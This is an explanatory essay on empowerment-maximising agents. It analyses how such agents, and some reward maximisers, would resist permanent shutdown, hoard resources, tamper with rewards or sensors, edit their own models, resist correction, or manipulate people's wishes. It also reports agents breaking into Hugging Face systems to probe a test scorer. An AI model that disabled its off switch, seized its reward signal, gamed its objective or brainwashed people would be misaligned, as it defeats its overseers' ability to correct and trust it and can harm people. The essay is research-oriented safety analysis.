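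The agent may accept a temporary shutdown. If an engineer offered to switch it off for one step and return it with 3 bits per step, it would expect $0.9 \times 30 = 27$ bits, compared with 20 for carrying on as before, so it would accept. An agent that allows maintenance may therefore still resist permanent shutdown, and tests that use only brief shutdowns would not reveal this.

Ringstrom's Self-Preserving Agent, which compares its empowerment before and after a plan, makes the same decision about permanent shutdown. Its expected loss is 1 bit of empowerment if it leaves the switch alone and zero if it disables the switch. So the behaviour doesn't depend on adding up empowerment over time.

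### POWER and the typical reward maximiser

The table shows that some reward maximisers protect themselves and others do not, but not which kind is more common. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, address this question mathematically. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and measure it with a quantity they write in capitals:

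$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $R$ is a reward function drawn from a probability distribution, and $V^*_R(s)$ is the highest expected return the agent can get from state $s$ under that reward. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent cannot change the state it is already in. The fraction in front turns the rest into an average reward per step, so the result does not grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

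One of their examples has two rooms and an off state. The right-hand room has two spots, and the agent can stay in either or walk between them. The left-hand room is the same except that the agent cannot stay in the upper spot and must return to the lower one. Each spot has an independent random reward between 0 and 1. The table compares POWER, at a discount factor of 0.9, with empowerment in the original fixed-horizon sense.

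| Where the agent is | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| Lower spot, left room | 1 bit | 0.59 |
| Lower spot, right room | 1 bit | 0.67 |

From the lower spot in either room, the agent can choose which of two spots to be in at the end of any horizon, so its empowerment is the same in both rooms. POWER is lower in the left room because an agent that likes the upper spot can be there only every other step.

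POWER also differs from empowerment in how it treats the off state. The off state has zero empowerment regardless of the reward function, but its average reward here is 0.5, because a reward function can give a high reward to being off just as it can to anything else. If the distribution contained only the reward function that gives 1 for being off and 0 elsewhere, the off state would have the most POWER.

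POWER depends on the distribution of rewards, so Turner and colleagues need a way to say what holds for "most" reward functions without choosing a distribution. They take any reward function and consider every way of assigning its rewards to the states. Suppose an agent can end up switched off, in the kitchen or in the hall, and stays there for good. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these three states in six ways, and being off is best in two of them. If there were a thousand other states instead of two, being off would be best in only one assignment in 1,001.

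The theorem generalises this count. For agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, at least half of the reassignments of any reward function favour ending up somewhere other than a given resting place. That resting place could be the off state or a particular spot in the middle of a room. A robot that favours ending up elsewhere can still pass through the spot, but it has to avoid the off state because it cannot leave it. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. If we keep the game's rules but replace its score with an arbitrary reward, the player will still tend to avoid dying immediately, because a living player can reach thousands of other resting places.

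A related theorem covers agents that discount the future by any amount, but it requires a stricter symmetry, in which one choice offers a copy of everything the other offers, with the states relabelled. Turner and colleagues say this symmetry is hard to satisfy. All of their results concern optimal policies in environments with finitely many states that the agent can fully observe. They acknowledge that most real tasks are only partly observable and that trained agents are rarely optimal in complicated environments, but they expect the main conclusions to carry over.

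An empowerment maximiser's objective guarantees that it will protect itself. The theorem shows that self-preservation is also a common side effect of maximising reward, but whether it occurs depends on the reward function.

### How much follows from the theorem?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorem gives little support to fears that AI systems will disempower humanity. He distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent would pursue power whatever the consequences. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. An argument that AI will cause catastrophe has to show that AI systems would lack such restraints.

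Thorstad also objects to the theorem itself. One objection is that avoiding shutdown is not the same as taking over. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad also cites Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people might not preserve an agent's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

Another objection is a thought experiment. Suppose a designer replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states (such as counting different sheep) that the agent can move between but never leave. By the theorem's way of counting, going to Dreamland would now be optimal for most reward functions, so the designer could make the agent harmless by telling it about Dreamland. If Turner and colleagues reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep are much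 the same, they give up the counting method that made shutdown look unattractive.

Thorstad's third objection is that the effect of rearranging rewards is weak evidence of what any actual agent will do. Most rearrangements of a decent person's values would make that person a criminal, but that doesn't mean the person nearly became one. Upbringing and moral learning make some values far more likely than others, and training may do the same for an AI system.

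This is the most serious of the three objections, and Turner and colleagues partly anticipate it. They note that designers try to choose good reward functions, which makes some rearrangements more likely than others, but that it may be hard to choose one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Later work relaxes the assumption that agents are optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a result by Turner and Tadepalli that many decision-makers tend to seek states with more options if someone can redirect them towards a wide range of goals. This work covers more kinds of agent, but it does not establish which goals training will produce.

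Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two sides. He asks what we could predict about agents that maximise expected utility in any finite decision tree if we knew nothing about their final goals. He concludes that power is useful for most goals in at least some sense, but that this often doesn't let us predict their behaviour, because we can't rank many choices by power without knowing what the agent wants.

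In the earlier choice between two reliable destinations and three unreliable ones, which option offers more power depends on how demanding the agent's goals are. If only one of the five places has any value to the agent, the unreliable option is better for three of the five possible goals. If four of the places are equally good and one is worthless, the reliable option is better in three of the five cases and ties in the other two.

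Tarsney finds that predictions improve for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This is because an option that lets an agent bring about any outcome is at least as good as any other, whatever the agent wants. The theorem's limits therefore matter least for the agents that would be most dangerous.

Most of this debate concerns how to infer behaviour from unknown goals, and that problem disappears when a designer chooses empowerment as the goal. We know that an empowerment maximiser prefers 20 bits to 11 without counting rearrangements. It can also always compare the two reliable destinations with the three unreliable ones, because the first option has 1 bit of empowerment and the second has 0.66. Thorstad's analogy with moral learning doesn't apply here, because an agent that maximises only empowerment has no other values to restrain it.

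Dreamland also works differently for an empowerment maximiser. If the agent's sensor can tell the sheep apart, a thousand freely accessible sheep offer about 10 bits of real empowerment, which would attract the agent. A designer could perhaps keep an agent busy this way. But the agent would lose all its empowerment if somebody cut the power, so it would have a reason to secure its electricity supply before entering Dreamland.

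Thorstad's distinction between avoiding shutdown and taking over still applies. The off-switch calculation shows that the agent would disable a switch, but whether it would also try to take over depends on how much other people's actions reduce its control.

### When an agent has a reason to accept shutdown

The agents in the table all know exactly what they are maximising. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) considers a robot that tries to do what a human wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. If the human is reasonably rational, waiting for the human's decision can be the robot's best choice.

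For example, suppose the robot assigns a 60% chance to its action being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance to it being worth −10. The expected value of acting at once is 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits, a perfectly rational human will allow the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. The off switch is useful to this robot because the human knows whether the action is good.

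The incentive disappears if the robot is certain. A robot that is sure the action is worth 10 gets 10 whether or not it waits, so it would act alone if waiting reduced that value even slightly. Human error also weakens the incentive. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, waiting is worth $6 - 10e$, which is better than acting at once only if $e$ is below 40%. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the choice depends on only five statistics.

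*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds a shutdown instruction to the preferences the human communicates. The robot can block the shutdown or cause it, but the aim is a robot that does neither and works effectively until someone else switches it off. To achieve this, the paper requires that preferences about the robot's work and preferences about shutdown do not depend on each other.

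This approach relies on the robot being able to learn something about the quantity it is trying to maximise from the human's decision. An empowerment maximiser's score depends on how its actions affect its own sensor. Its operators may decide to shut it down because they know it is doing harm, but harm to them does not reduce its empowerment, whereas permanent shutdown reduces it to zero.

An empowerment maximiser can be wrong about the world, so it may have a reason to listen to people. If an operator warns it about a cliff missing from its model, it should stop. But the warning corrects only its prediction of how much control it will have, and no such correction can make permanent shutdown the better choice. The operator cannot correct the objective itself, because the agent is not uncertain about it.

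Like an empowerment maximiser, a reward maximiser that is certain of a fixed reward of 1 per step has no reason to defer to humans. But a designer can give a reward maximiser such a reason by making it maximise a human preference that it is uncertain about. To give an empowerment maximiser the same reason, the designer has to add something to empowerment or replace it.

### Options the agent never uses

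An empowerment maximiser may also collect options that it never uses. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that could not climb. Digging down would have left it with fewer places to go, because it could not get back up, so it stayed on the surface, usually where it had started. But its empowerment estimate still counted the underground locations it could have reached by digging, so the agent valued its situation partly for places it was never going to visit.

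An off switch that the agent controls would have similar value. Suppose the agent can bring about four outcomes, and its sensor also registers whether it is on or off. Being able to turn itself off adds a fifth outcome, which raises its empowerment from 2 bits to 2.32. The agent would therefore try to keep the switch working but would never press it. Its ability to shut itself down would not mean that it would let anyone else do so.

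An empowerment maximiser also hoards materials to keep its options open. Suppose a piece of wood can become any one of four ornaments. The agent has 2 bits of choice while it holds the wood, and loses them once it carves an ornament. It will use the wood only if doing so opens up at least as many possibilities as it closes. In the lava world, the agent gave up its block of earth to make a bridge because the bridge let it reach more places. Similarly, a crafting table in Crafter uses up materials but lets the agent make other tools.

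Ji and colleagues describe their agents as gathering empowerment and then spending it. The spending happens because the training procedure switches to a skill on a schedule, not because of the drive towards highly empowered states.

Each additional option is worth less than the one before, as with Ringstrom's key, but the gain never reaches zero. The agent will therefore keep accumulating resources unless doing so has a drawback. A reward maximiser with no limit on its reward may also hoard, but one that has finished its task no longer needs resources.

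Salge and colleagues mention a variant called sustainable empowerment that would discourage some of this. It counts only the states from which the agent could get back to where it started. The agent that cannot climb would no longer get credit for states underground, and an agent that could not restart itself would get none for being able to switch itself off. An agent using this variant would still get credit for reversible options it never used, and it would still lose all of them if somebody shut it down.

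### What weakens the motive

A short horizon weakens the motive to resist shutdown. In the spreading-lava experiment, the agents at first moved around and dug much as they would have without lava, because it cut off very few locations. They began to respond only when it blocked more of the paths they could simulate. Discounting has a similar effect. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent with 2 bits of empowerment per step loses only about 0.0005 bits if shutdown is certain but 100 steps away, and about 7 bits if it is ten steps away. An agent may therefore have little reason to disable a shutdown switch until shutdown is near.

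An agent whose world model contains no off switch has no reason to disable one. Salge and colleagues gave their agents an exact model that included the lava, but an agent that learns its model might never have experienced a shutdown. Designers could try to prevent it from experiencing one, but the agent might infer what the switch does from other evidence, and a better world model would make this more likely. Alternatively, designers could ensure that the agent always restarts with the same abilities. Its model would then represent shutdown as a pause, which would reduce its empowerment only a little, provided that the agent never had reason to expect a permanent shutdown.

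An agent may also be unable to prevent people from switching it off. A robot vacuum cannot stop its owner from removing the battery, and an agent with a poor planner might not find a way to prevent shutdown even if one existed. This protection, too, would weaken as the agent became more capable.

It is less clear how this applies to today's language models, which were not built to maximise empowerment. *The Veto Variable* leaves open whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable. It also notes Turner's own warning that trained policies do not optimise reward, so it is risky to infer their behaviour from theorems about optimal policies.

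Thorstad offers more optimistic evidence. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model he describes as far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds. This suggests that such a model can recognise when a badly specified goal should not override everything else. But GPT-4o only had to describe what it would do, and neither question involved a switch it could disable.

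## Does removing the reward signal remove reward hacking?

A robot vacuum that stores its reward in memory could increase that reward by overwriting the stored number instead of cleaning. An agent with no stored reward can't do this, but it still has an objective and may score well on it in ways its designers did not intend.

### Why a reward maximiser might seize its reward

In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would take control of the process that delivers its reward. Cohen explained the argument with a thought experiment in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent has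 to learn which actions raise the reward.

Everything the agent has experienced fits with the reward being either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. To find out which, the agent can hold a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera. The reward becomes 1, so the agent learns that only the number the camera sees determines the reward. Its best plan is then to keep a high number in front of the camera and stop anyone from removing it.

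The argument rests on six assumptions:

- The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs an experiment when the answer is worth more than the cost.
- It does not start out almost certain that the reward comes from the box.
- Experiments are cheap.
- Some course of action open to the agent would give it lasting control of the reward.
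- A much more capable agent will probably beat the people who try to stop it, if the contest is winnable.

The value of the experiment depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the box is likely to stay at 0.5, the agent gives the camera explanation a 1% chance, and running the test means giving up 1 unit of reward. If the camera explanation is right, the agent can gain an extra 0.5 on every later step. With $N$ steps left, the expected gain is $0.01 \times 0.5 \times N$, so the test is worthwhile if more than 200 steps remain. An agent that looks far enough ahead would therefore test even an explanation to which it assigns a low probability, while one that counts only its next five rewards would not.

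People would switch the agent off if they caught it covering the camera, so covering it works only if the agent can also overpower them. Cohen expects the agent to use all the energy it can get to protect the camera, even against a comet, because each precaution makes maximum reward slightly more likely. He and Hutter concluded in an article for The Decoder that humanity would probably not survive if such an agent were deployed.

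The assumptions do not hold for every agent. A chess program has no reason to model a world where someone could tamper with the computer that scores its games, because being rewarded for winning is a far simpler explanation of its rewards. Cohen also says he has designed an agent that violates the assumption about rational planning, and he thinks it could be safe.

Designers might try to teach the agent that false numbers do not count by holding some up to the camera during training and pressing a button to cancel the reward. The agent could still conclude that the reward is whatever number the camera sees when nobody presses the button. Cohen thinks tricks like this might make that explanation too complicated for the agent to consider, but he has not shown that they would.

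Alex Turner raises a more basic objection, that trained policies do not necessarily pursue reward. On this view, reward is like a breeder who selects the dogs that perform best, and the dogs need never learn that anyone is selecting them. Cohen replies that an agent facing one unfamiliar video game after another has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do. It can then interfere with that observation. This reply is good for agents that keep learning their task from feedback, but weaker for a system that learned a fixed task in training and no longer needs a score.

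In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. This fits Cohen's claim that capable agents investigate where their score comes from. It is weaker evidence for the rest of his argument, because the agents were trying to pass a test, not to secure maximum reward forever.

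### Judging plans by the present reward function

One remedy is to change which reward function the agent uses when it plans. Suppose the vacuum considers overwriting its reward function so that every step earns 1,000. If it scores the plan with the reward function it would have afterwards, the plan looks excellent. If it uses its present function, the plan leaves the kitchen dirty and scores zero. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) writes the change as

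$$\sum_{t>k} R(s_t;\theta_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t>k} R(s_t;\theta_k)$$

where $\theta_t$ is the reward function in force at step $t$ and $k$ is the present step. The agent needs a world model to do this, because it has to predict future states before it can judge them.

The paper illustrates the remedy with a small grid. The agent is supposed to carry diamonds to a goal area, but its reward function mistakenly favours rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent walks past. The agent can also change the function by stepping on certain tiles.

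| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Changes the function to reward both, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its present function and allows for later changes to it | Avoids the user and the tiles, and gathers rocks |
| Uses its present function and plans as if it will never change | Doesn't avoid the user or use the tiles, and gathers diamonds |
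| Tries to learn which reward the user intended | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds |

An agent that foresees changes to its reward function protects its current function, even if that function is wrong. An agent that ignores future changes has no such incentive, so the user can correct it, but it also has no reason to protect a correct function from accidents.

An agent that learns the intended reward doesn't resist correction either, and can prepare for several possible goals. However, it may go too far in seeking information, for instance by forcefully interrogating the user. It also depends on the designer's assumptions about how the user's behaviour reveals the intended reward. If those assumptions are wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

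These remedies protect the reward function but not the information it receives. In another version of the grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. The current reward function would count the pictures as diamonds, so the agent fills its view with them and walks to the goal area. To prevent this, designers could base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world rather than the raw image. A good world model includes the pictures on the lens, so adding them would not change the agent's estimate of how many diamonds it has delivered.

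Ringstrom's planner already resembles an agent with these protections. It scores a plan by how much control its world model predicts the agent will have afterwards, so writing "20 bits" into memory would not improve any plan. By contrast, the policies of Ji and colleagues' SEE agent learn from a reward that the program calculates and stores. A sufficiently capable agent of that design could take control of the stored reward, even though no designer supplies a task reward.

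### The delusion box

An agent without a reward signal still has sensors. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what agents would do if they could choose what their sensors reported. Their thought experiment puts a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. At each step, the agent acts on the world and gives the box a program, which can pass the world's output on unchanged or replace it with anything the agent chooses.

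They considered four idealised agents that learn about their environment with unlimited computing power. The reward-seeking agent receives its reward as part of its observations, so it programs the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. If it would otherwise expect an average reward of $\bar r$, it starts using the box at the latest when it believes that the box exists with probability

$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

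An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 would therefore use the box once it was two-thirds sure of it.

The result doesn't depend on a reward signal. The goal-seeking agent has a built-in goal, but it judges success by its observations, and each extra step halves the value of success. If reaching the goal would take ten steps in the world, while the box could display convincing observations in three, the agent needs to be only $2^{3-10}$, or about 0.8%, sure that the box will work before using it. The prediction-seeking agent scores a point each time it predicts its next observation correctly, so it has the box produce a perfectly predictable sequence.

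Only the knowledge-seeking agent does not use the box constantly. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible, and it can learn nothing about the world from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best design for a general AI. They argue for most of these results informally rather than proving them, and they do not consider what a knowledge-seeking agent might do to people to learn more.

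The box also affects how the agents treat danger. When Ring and Orseau let the environment alter an agent's program, the reward-seeking agent came to act as if its only aim were to survive. The box guarantees it maximum reward as long as its program stays intact, so nothing else matters to it. It can still watch for threats because it only has to falsify its reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, which blinds them to danger, so they might look for a safe place before using the box.

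### A screen in front of the camera

Ring and Orseau did not consider an empowerment maximiser, but the definition of empowerment implies that it would use a delusion box. The box turns the agent's instructions directly into observations, so it is the best channel from actions to sensors that the agent could have.

Suppose an agent can put a room into eight states, which gives it 3 bits of empowerment. It then finds a screen with 20 squares, each of which it can turn black or white. The screen can show $2^{20}$ images, just over a million, so an agent that puts it in front of its camera has 20 bits. Controlling the screen therefore gives nearly seven times as much empowerment as controlling the room. This example is derived from the formula, not from an experiment. The nearest published evidence comes from Ji and colleagues' robots.

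The agent can use the screen only if it has enough actions to choose between the images. If it has eight possible actions at each step, it can convey at most 3 bits per step, so with a horizon of one step the screen gives it no more empowerment than the room. It needs seven steps to be able to select any of the million images. Designers want longer horizons because these let the agent recognise useful places, but they also make the screen more attractive.

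A sensor with fewer distinct readings would help, but it wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose the camera can distinguish only eight images, which limits the agent's empowerment to 3 bits through either the screen or the room. If the agent's actions in the room produce the intended state nine times in ten and otherwise produce one of the other seven at random, the room provides 2.25 bits. The screen always shows the intended image, so it provides the full 3 bits and the agent still prefers it.

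In ordinary reward tampering, a reward-seeking agent fixes its reward at 1 and leaves it there. An empowerment maximiser would have no use for a fixed image, because a sensor that always gives the same reading carries no information. Random static would be equally worthless to it, so it would seek a screen that responds to its actions. An agent that maximises potential empowerment might then sit in front of the screen without changing the picture, because it values the ability to change it.

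It may also be wrong to call this tampering, since the agent really controls the screen. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* points out that putting a picture in front of a camera doesn't change how the camera works, because it still shows whatever is in front of it. We call the picture a fake only because it misrepresents the things that matter for the task. An empowerment maximiser has no task, so its objective gives it no reason to treat the room as more real or more important than the screen.

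The agent would have some reason to look past the screen. It needs information about threats to its power supply, and if the screen covers only part of its view, it can control the room as well, for a total of 23 bits of empowerment. These are reasons to watch the world and stay in operation, but they don't make the agent do anything useful in the room.

### High scores from tiny movements

Ji and colleagues ran into a simpler version of the problem with a walking robot. Its joints can take any angle, so a perfectly precise sensor could distinguish infinitely many. Unless something limits that precision, empowerment in a continuous world can be infinite. A classifier flexible enough to detect every difference can therefore produce very high empowerment estimates for skills that barely change anything.

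For example, suppose a sensor can distinguish 1,000 positions as a joint turns through one degree. An agent that controls the joint precisely gets almost 10 bits of empowerment from movements nobody would notice, but only 3 bits from being able to walk reliably to any of eight places in the arena.

In Ji and colleagues' Ant experiment, the classifier and the policies overfitted to small movements, so the measured information was high but the behaviour was not meaningful. This is reward hacking in the ordinary sense, even though nobody wrote a task reward.

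One remedy is to add random noise to the states the classifier sees during training, so that it can't identify a skill from movements smaller than the noise. If the noise left only four of the joint's 1,000 positions distinguishable, the twitch would yield about 2 bits, and walking would become the better choice.

Noise works when the unwanted differences are small. It would do little about a screen whose squares are clearly black or white, and too much noise could hide a small change that matters, such as the position of a switch. The right amount also depends on the environment. Ji and colleagues used five times as much noise for the walking robot as for the gripper with cubes, and none in Craftax-Classic.

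### Errors in the agent's model

An agent that calculates empowerment from a learned model can also score well by finding places where the model is wrong. Suppose it compares 1,000 places that each offer 2 bits of empowerment, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. The highest estimate will be about 3.6 bits on average. The agent will choose that place, although it is no better than the others. This overestimate grows, on average, as the agent compares more places.

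A reward maximiser that plans with a learned model has the same problem, but it can discover its mistake more easily. If the model predicts a reward of 10 and the agent receives 0, the agent can correct the model at once. No sensor measures empowerment, because empowerment depends on what the agent could do, not just what it did. To check an estimate of 3.6 bits, the agent would have to show that it can bring about roughly 12 different outcomes on purpose.

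If an agent overestimates how empowered it is in a state, trying out its options there would expose the error. But an agent whose only objective is to be in a highly empowered state may stop there and never test its options. SEE reduces this risk by practising skills in the states its empowerment-seeking policy reaches.

Picking the option with the highest estimated value can distort an agent's learning as well as its plans. Ji and colleagues report this problem with learned estimates, though not with a world model. To reuse their robots' old experience, they relabel it with whichever skill has the highest estimated return. They acknowledge that this introduces bias and makes some skills collapse, but they keep it because it helps the method scale.

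The planner could cause more serious trouble if it could edit its own model. Suppose it could install a model in which every state offered 20 bits of empowerment. It would make the change if it evaluated the result with the new model. If it used its current model instead, it would predict that acting on false beliefs would reduce its real control, and it would leave the model alone.

This has a similar drawback to protecting a reward function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* finds that an agent whose reward depends on its beliefs may have an incentive to preserve the model that produces them. Two models can represent the same belief differently. For example, "90% sure the kitchen is dirty" could be (0.9, 0.1) in one and (0.1, 0.9) in the other. If a harmless update switched between these representations, an unchanged reward function could favour the opposite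 behaviour, so an agent that foresaw this might resist the update. An empowerment maximiser could have a similar incentive to stop its operators from changing which outcomes its model distinguishes.

### Changing the sensors and actions

Because empowerment depends on the agent's sensors and actions, the agent can raise it by changing either. Suppose a robot vacuum fits itself with ten lamps and sensors that detect which are lit. If its horizon is long enough to set all ten, the lamps add 10 bits of empowerment, while choosing between two rooms adds at most 1 bit. New actions can also raise empowerment, because the number of possible action sequences limits how many outcomes the agent can choose among.

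A designer could apply the earlier remedy and have the vacuum judge every plan by its present sensor. That sensor reports only which room the vacuum is in, so the lamps would add nothing to its calculated empowerment. A new sensor that allowed the vacuum to find dirt would also add nothing, because the calculation can't distinguish a useful improvement from a useless one. The remedy also doesn't address the screen, which changes what the camera sees without changing the camera.

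A better objective would measure the agent's control over its beliefs about the room, much as belief-based rewards use beliefs to measure progress on a task. A screen in front of the camera would not change those beliefs if the agent's model accounted for the screen. But someone has to specify that the objective should count only control over the room, even though the room and the screen are both part of the world.

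### Does choosing the variables bring the problem back?

In their experiments, Ji and colleagues restricted the classifier to the ball's position, the cubes' positions or the agent's inventory, partly because the agent might otherwise gain empowerment by controlling meaningless things.

The restriction limits which observations count toward the objective, but the policy still receives all of them. This helps the agent act well but may make tampering easier. An agent that needs its camera to find its way has a reason not to cover the camera. But if a separate sensor measured the ball's position, a capable agent could interfere with that sensor and still see where it was going. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point about agents whose reward function uses different observations from their own.

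Choosing variables requires less detail than writing a reward function. A designer who includes the ball's position doesn't have to say where the ball should go or how much reward each place earns. The agent prepares for many tasks with the ball, and somebody can choose one later.

The designer still has to decide what matters, however, and can choose badly even if the sensors are accurate. Suppose the designer of a household robot includes the position of every object and which way up it is. If the robot finds 20 coins on a table and has time to turn over any of them, it can make $2^{20}$ patterns of heads and tails. The coins are then worth 20 bits, the same as the screen, because empowerment depends on the number of distinguishable outcomes, regardless of how much anyone cares about the differences between them. The designer could exclude coins, but the robot might find dominoes or buttons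 next.

Even a sensible variable can encourage the wrong behaviour. Suppose the variable records whether each of ten plates is whole or broken, and the robot can break plates but not mend them. With ten whole plates and enough time, the robot can choose any set of them to break, which gives it 10 bits of empowerment. A robot that maximises potential empowerment will protect the plates so that it can still break them, while one that maximises effective empowerment will smash a different set each time. Ji and colleagues left health out of their measure for a similar reason.

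Zhou and colleagues also object that empowerment depends on how someone outside the agent defines its states. They would have the agent measure its control over its own library of knowledge, such as short programs for producing melodies. The agent would score a library by how many different versions of it the agent could deliberately create. A program that can produce any melody but changes unpredictably when the agent adjusts it would score badly because the agent can't control the result.

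This moves the problem inside the agent without removing it. A library of trivial programs might still score well if the agent could alter them in many predictable ways. Zhou and colleagues guard against useless additions by considering a new program for the library only if it has helped with a task. In their example, the agent is rewarded for how closely its playing matches a target melody, so they still need a reward function to decide which programs are worth keeping.

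## Would it be safer for an AI system to maximise human empowerment?

An agent that maximises its own empowerment has reason to resist shutdown, hoard materials and sit in front of a screen. These problems depend partly on whose control the agent measures, which a designer can change. An AI system that maximises the capacity of the channel from a person's actions to what happens next will try to increase what that person can do.

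### A substitute for Asimov's laws

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposes empowerment as an alternative to Isaac Asimov's rules for his fictional robots. Asimov's robots may not harm people or let them come to harm. They must obey orders unless doing so would break the first rule, and protect themselves unless doing so would break either of the other two. Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017) notes that Asimov meant readers to see the rules' hidden conflicts and loopholes. An engineer would also have to define harm for a robot.

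Salge and Polani describe three similar aims in terms of empowerment: the robot preserves itself, protects its human partner and responds to what that person does. A dead person has no empowerment and an injured one usually has less, so the robot has a reason to prevent death and injury even without a definition of harm. It also has a reason not to overprotect people, since locking someone indoors for their safety would leave them with fewer options. The robot doesn't need to understand human language for any of this, and the same formula works for robots with very different bodies. Salge and Polani's proof-of-principle scenarios show that the idea can be put into practice, but not that it is safe in a highly capable system.

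### Why options might stand in for values

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI alignment, applied the idea to AI systems more capable than people. He argues that such a system would not need a detailed model of human values, because supplying health, wealth, knowledge and freedom of action would benefit nearly everyone in the long run, whatever they turn out to want.

His argument takes the form of a choice. At least one of these statements, he says, must be true:

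- Agents with different goals do not converge on seeking empowerment in realistic environments.
- An approximation of empowerment is no use as a drive for a highly capable AI system.
- Such a system will not learn models of itself and of others.
- An altruistic system differs from a selfish one only in whose empowerment it maximises.

Cannell rejects the first three and therefore accepts the fourth. His rejection of the third is well founded, because a system that plans among people has to predict what they will do. It is less clear that he is right to reject the second, since the practical methods that work best in complicated environments depart from the definition of empowerment. His case against the first relies on instrumental convergence, and the theorems about instrumental convergence hold only under conditions that real tasks may not meet.

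Even if Cannell is right about the first three statements, the fourth does not follow. One reader objected that all four could be false, and the argument does not rule this out. A system may be able to calculate a person's empowerment even if its designers don't know how to make it pursue that quantity. Cannell treats making it do so as a separate problem that every proposal for a safe AI system has to solve.

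Convergence also concerns means, which people eventually want to use. A commenter defending the argument under *Reaction to "Empowerment is (almost) All We Need"* accepts that empowerment matches a person's goals exactly only as their discount factor approaches 1. At that limit, every agent has the same plan, to take control of the universe. Suppose a person's savings grow by 5% a year and an AI system measures their empowerment by what they could buy in 50 years. Spending £100 on dinner today would then cost them £1,147 of future purchases. A longer horizon raises the cost further, so the system would oppose spending money on any dinner out, even though people save partly to pay for such things.

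In response, Cannell proposes combining two objectives. The system would learn people's short-term wishes in the usual ways and use empowerment for the long term, where he thinks values are hardest to learn and most likely to change. This division is reasonable, but it loses part of the appeal of using empowerment alone, because the system must now learn some human values and somebody must decide how much weight to give them.

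He also admits that an altruistic system would begin by gathering power for itself, because it could then do more for people later. A selfish system would begin the same way, so a system's early words and actions might not reveal which kind it was.

### What the measure leaves out

Critics of Cannell's post described how an AI system could accumulate resources and then hand them to a person, or could brainwash the person into wanting power more, so that they accumulate resources for themselves. Either might raise the person's empowerment for years, but only the first is welcome.

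Whether the formula favours brainwashing depends on the version. Potential empowerment at a single moment is a maximum over the ways the person could act, so it stays the same when their wishes change. A system that adds up potential empowerment over time has a reason to change those wishes. Suppose someone living in a city has 3 bits of empowerment at every step and wants to retire to a remote cabin, where they would have 1 bit. Over ten steps the total would be 30 bits in the city and 10 in the cabin, so the system gains 20 bits by talking them out of moving. A system that maximises effective empowerment has a more direct reason, because a person with fixed habits has little effective empowerment and would have more if they behaved less predictably.

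Cannell replies that a system far more capable than people would do better to create wealth on its own than to make someone a better earner. But the system could do both. He adds that the system must preserve the person's identity, or it would no longer be measuring the same person's empowerment. One critic answered that this only limits how far the system may go, and that within the limit it would still remove whatever distinguishes the person from someone who wants only power.

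Another objection involves a person whose every action passes through a box, which encrypts it and uses the result to decide the future of the universe. Suppose the person has 20 switches, and each of the million or so settings reliably leads to a different future. An AI system using its own knowledge of the code would calculate that the person has 20 bits of empowerment. But the person doesn't know the code, so they would get the future they wanted about one time in a million.

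The system could instead calculate empowerment from what the person knows. Their empowerment would then be close to zero, as it is for someone who doesn't know how a light switch is wired. That removes the attraction of the box, but the system would need an accurate model of what each person knows and can work out.

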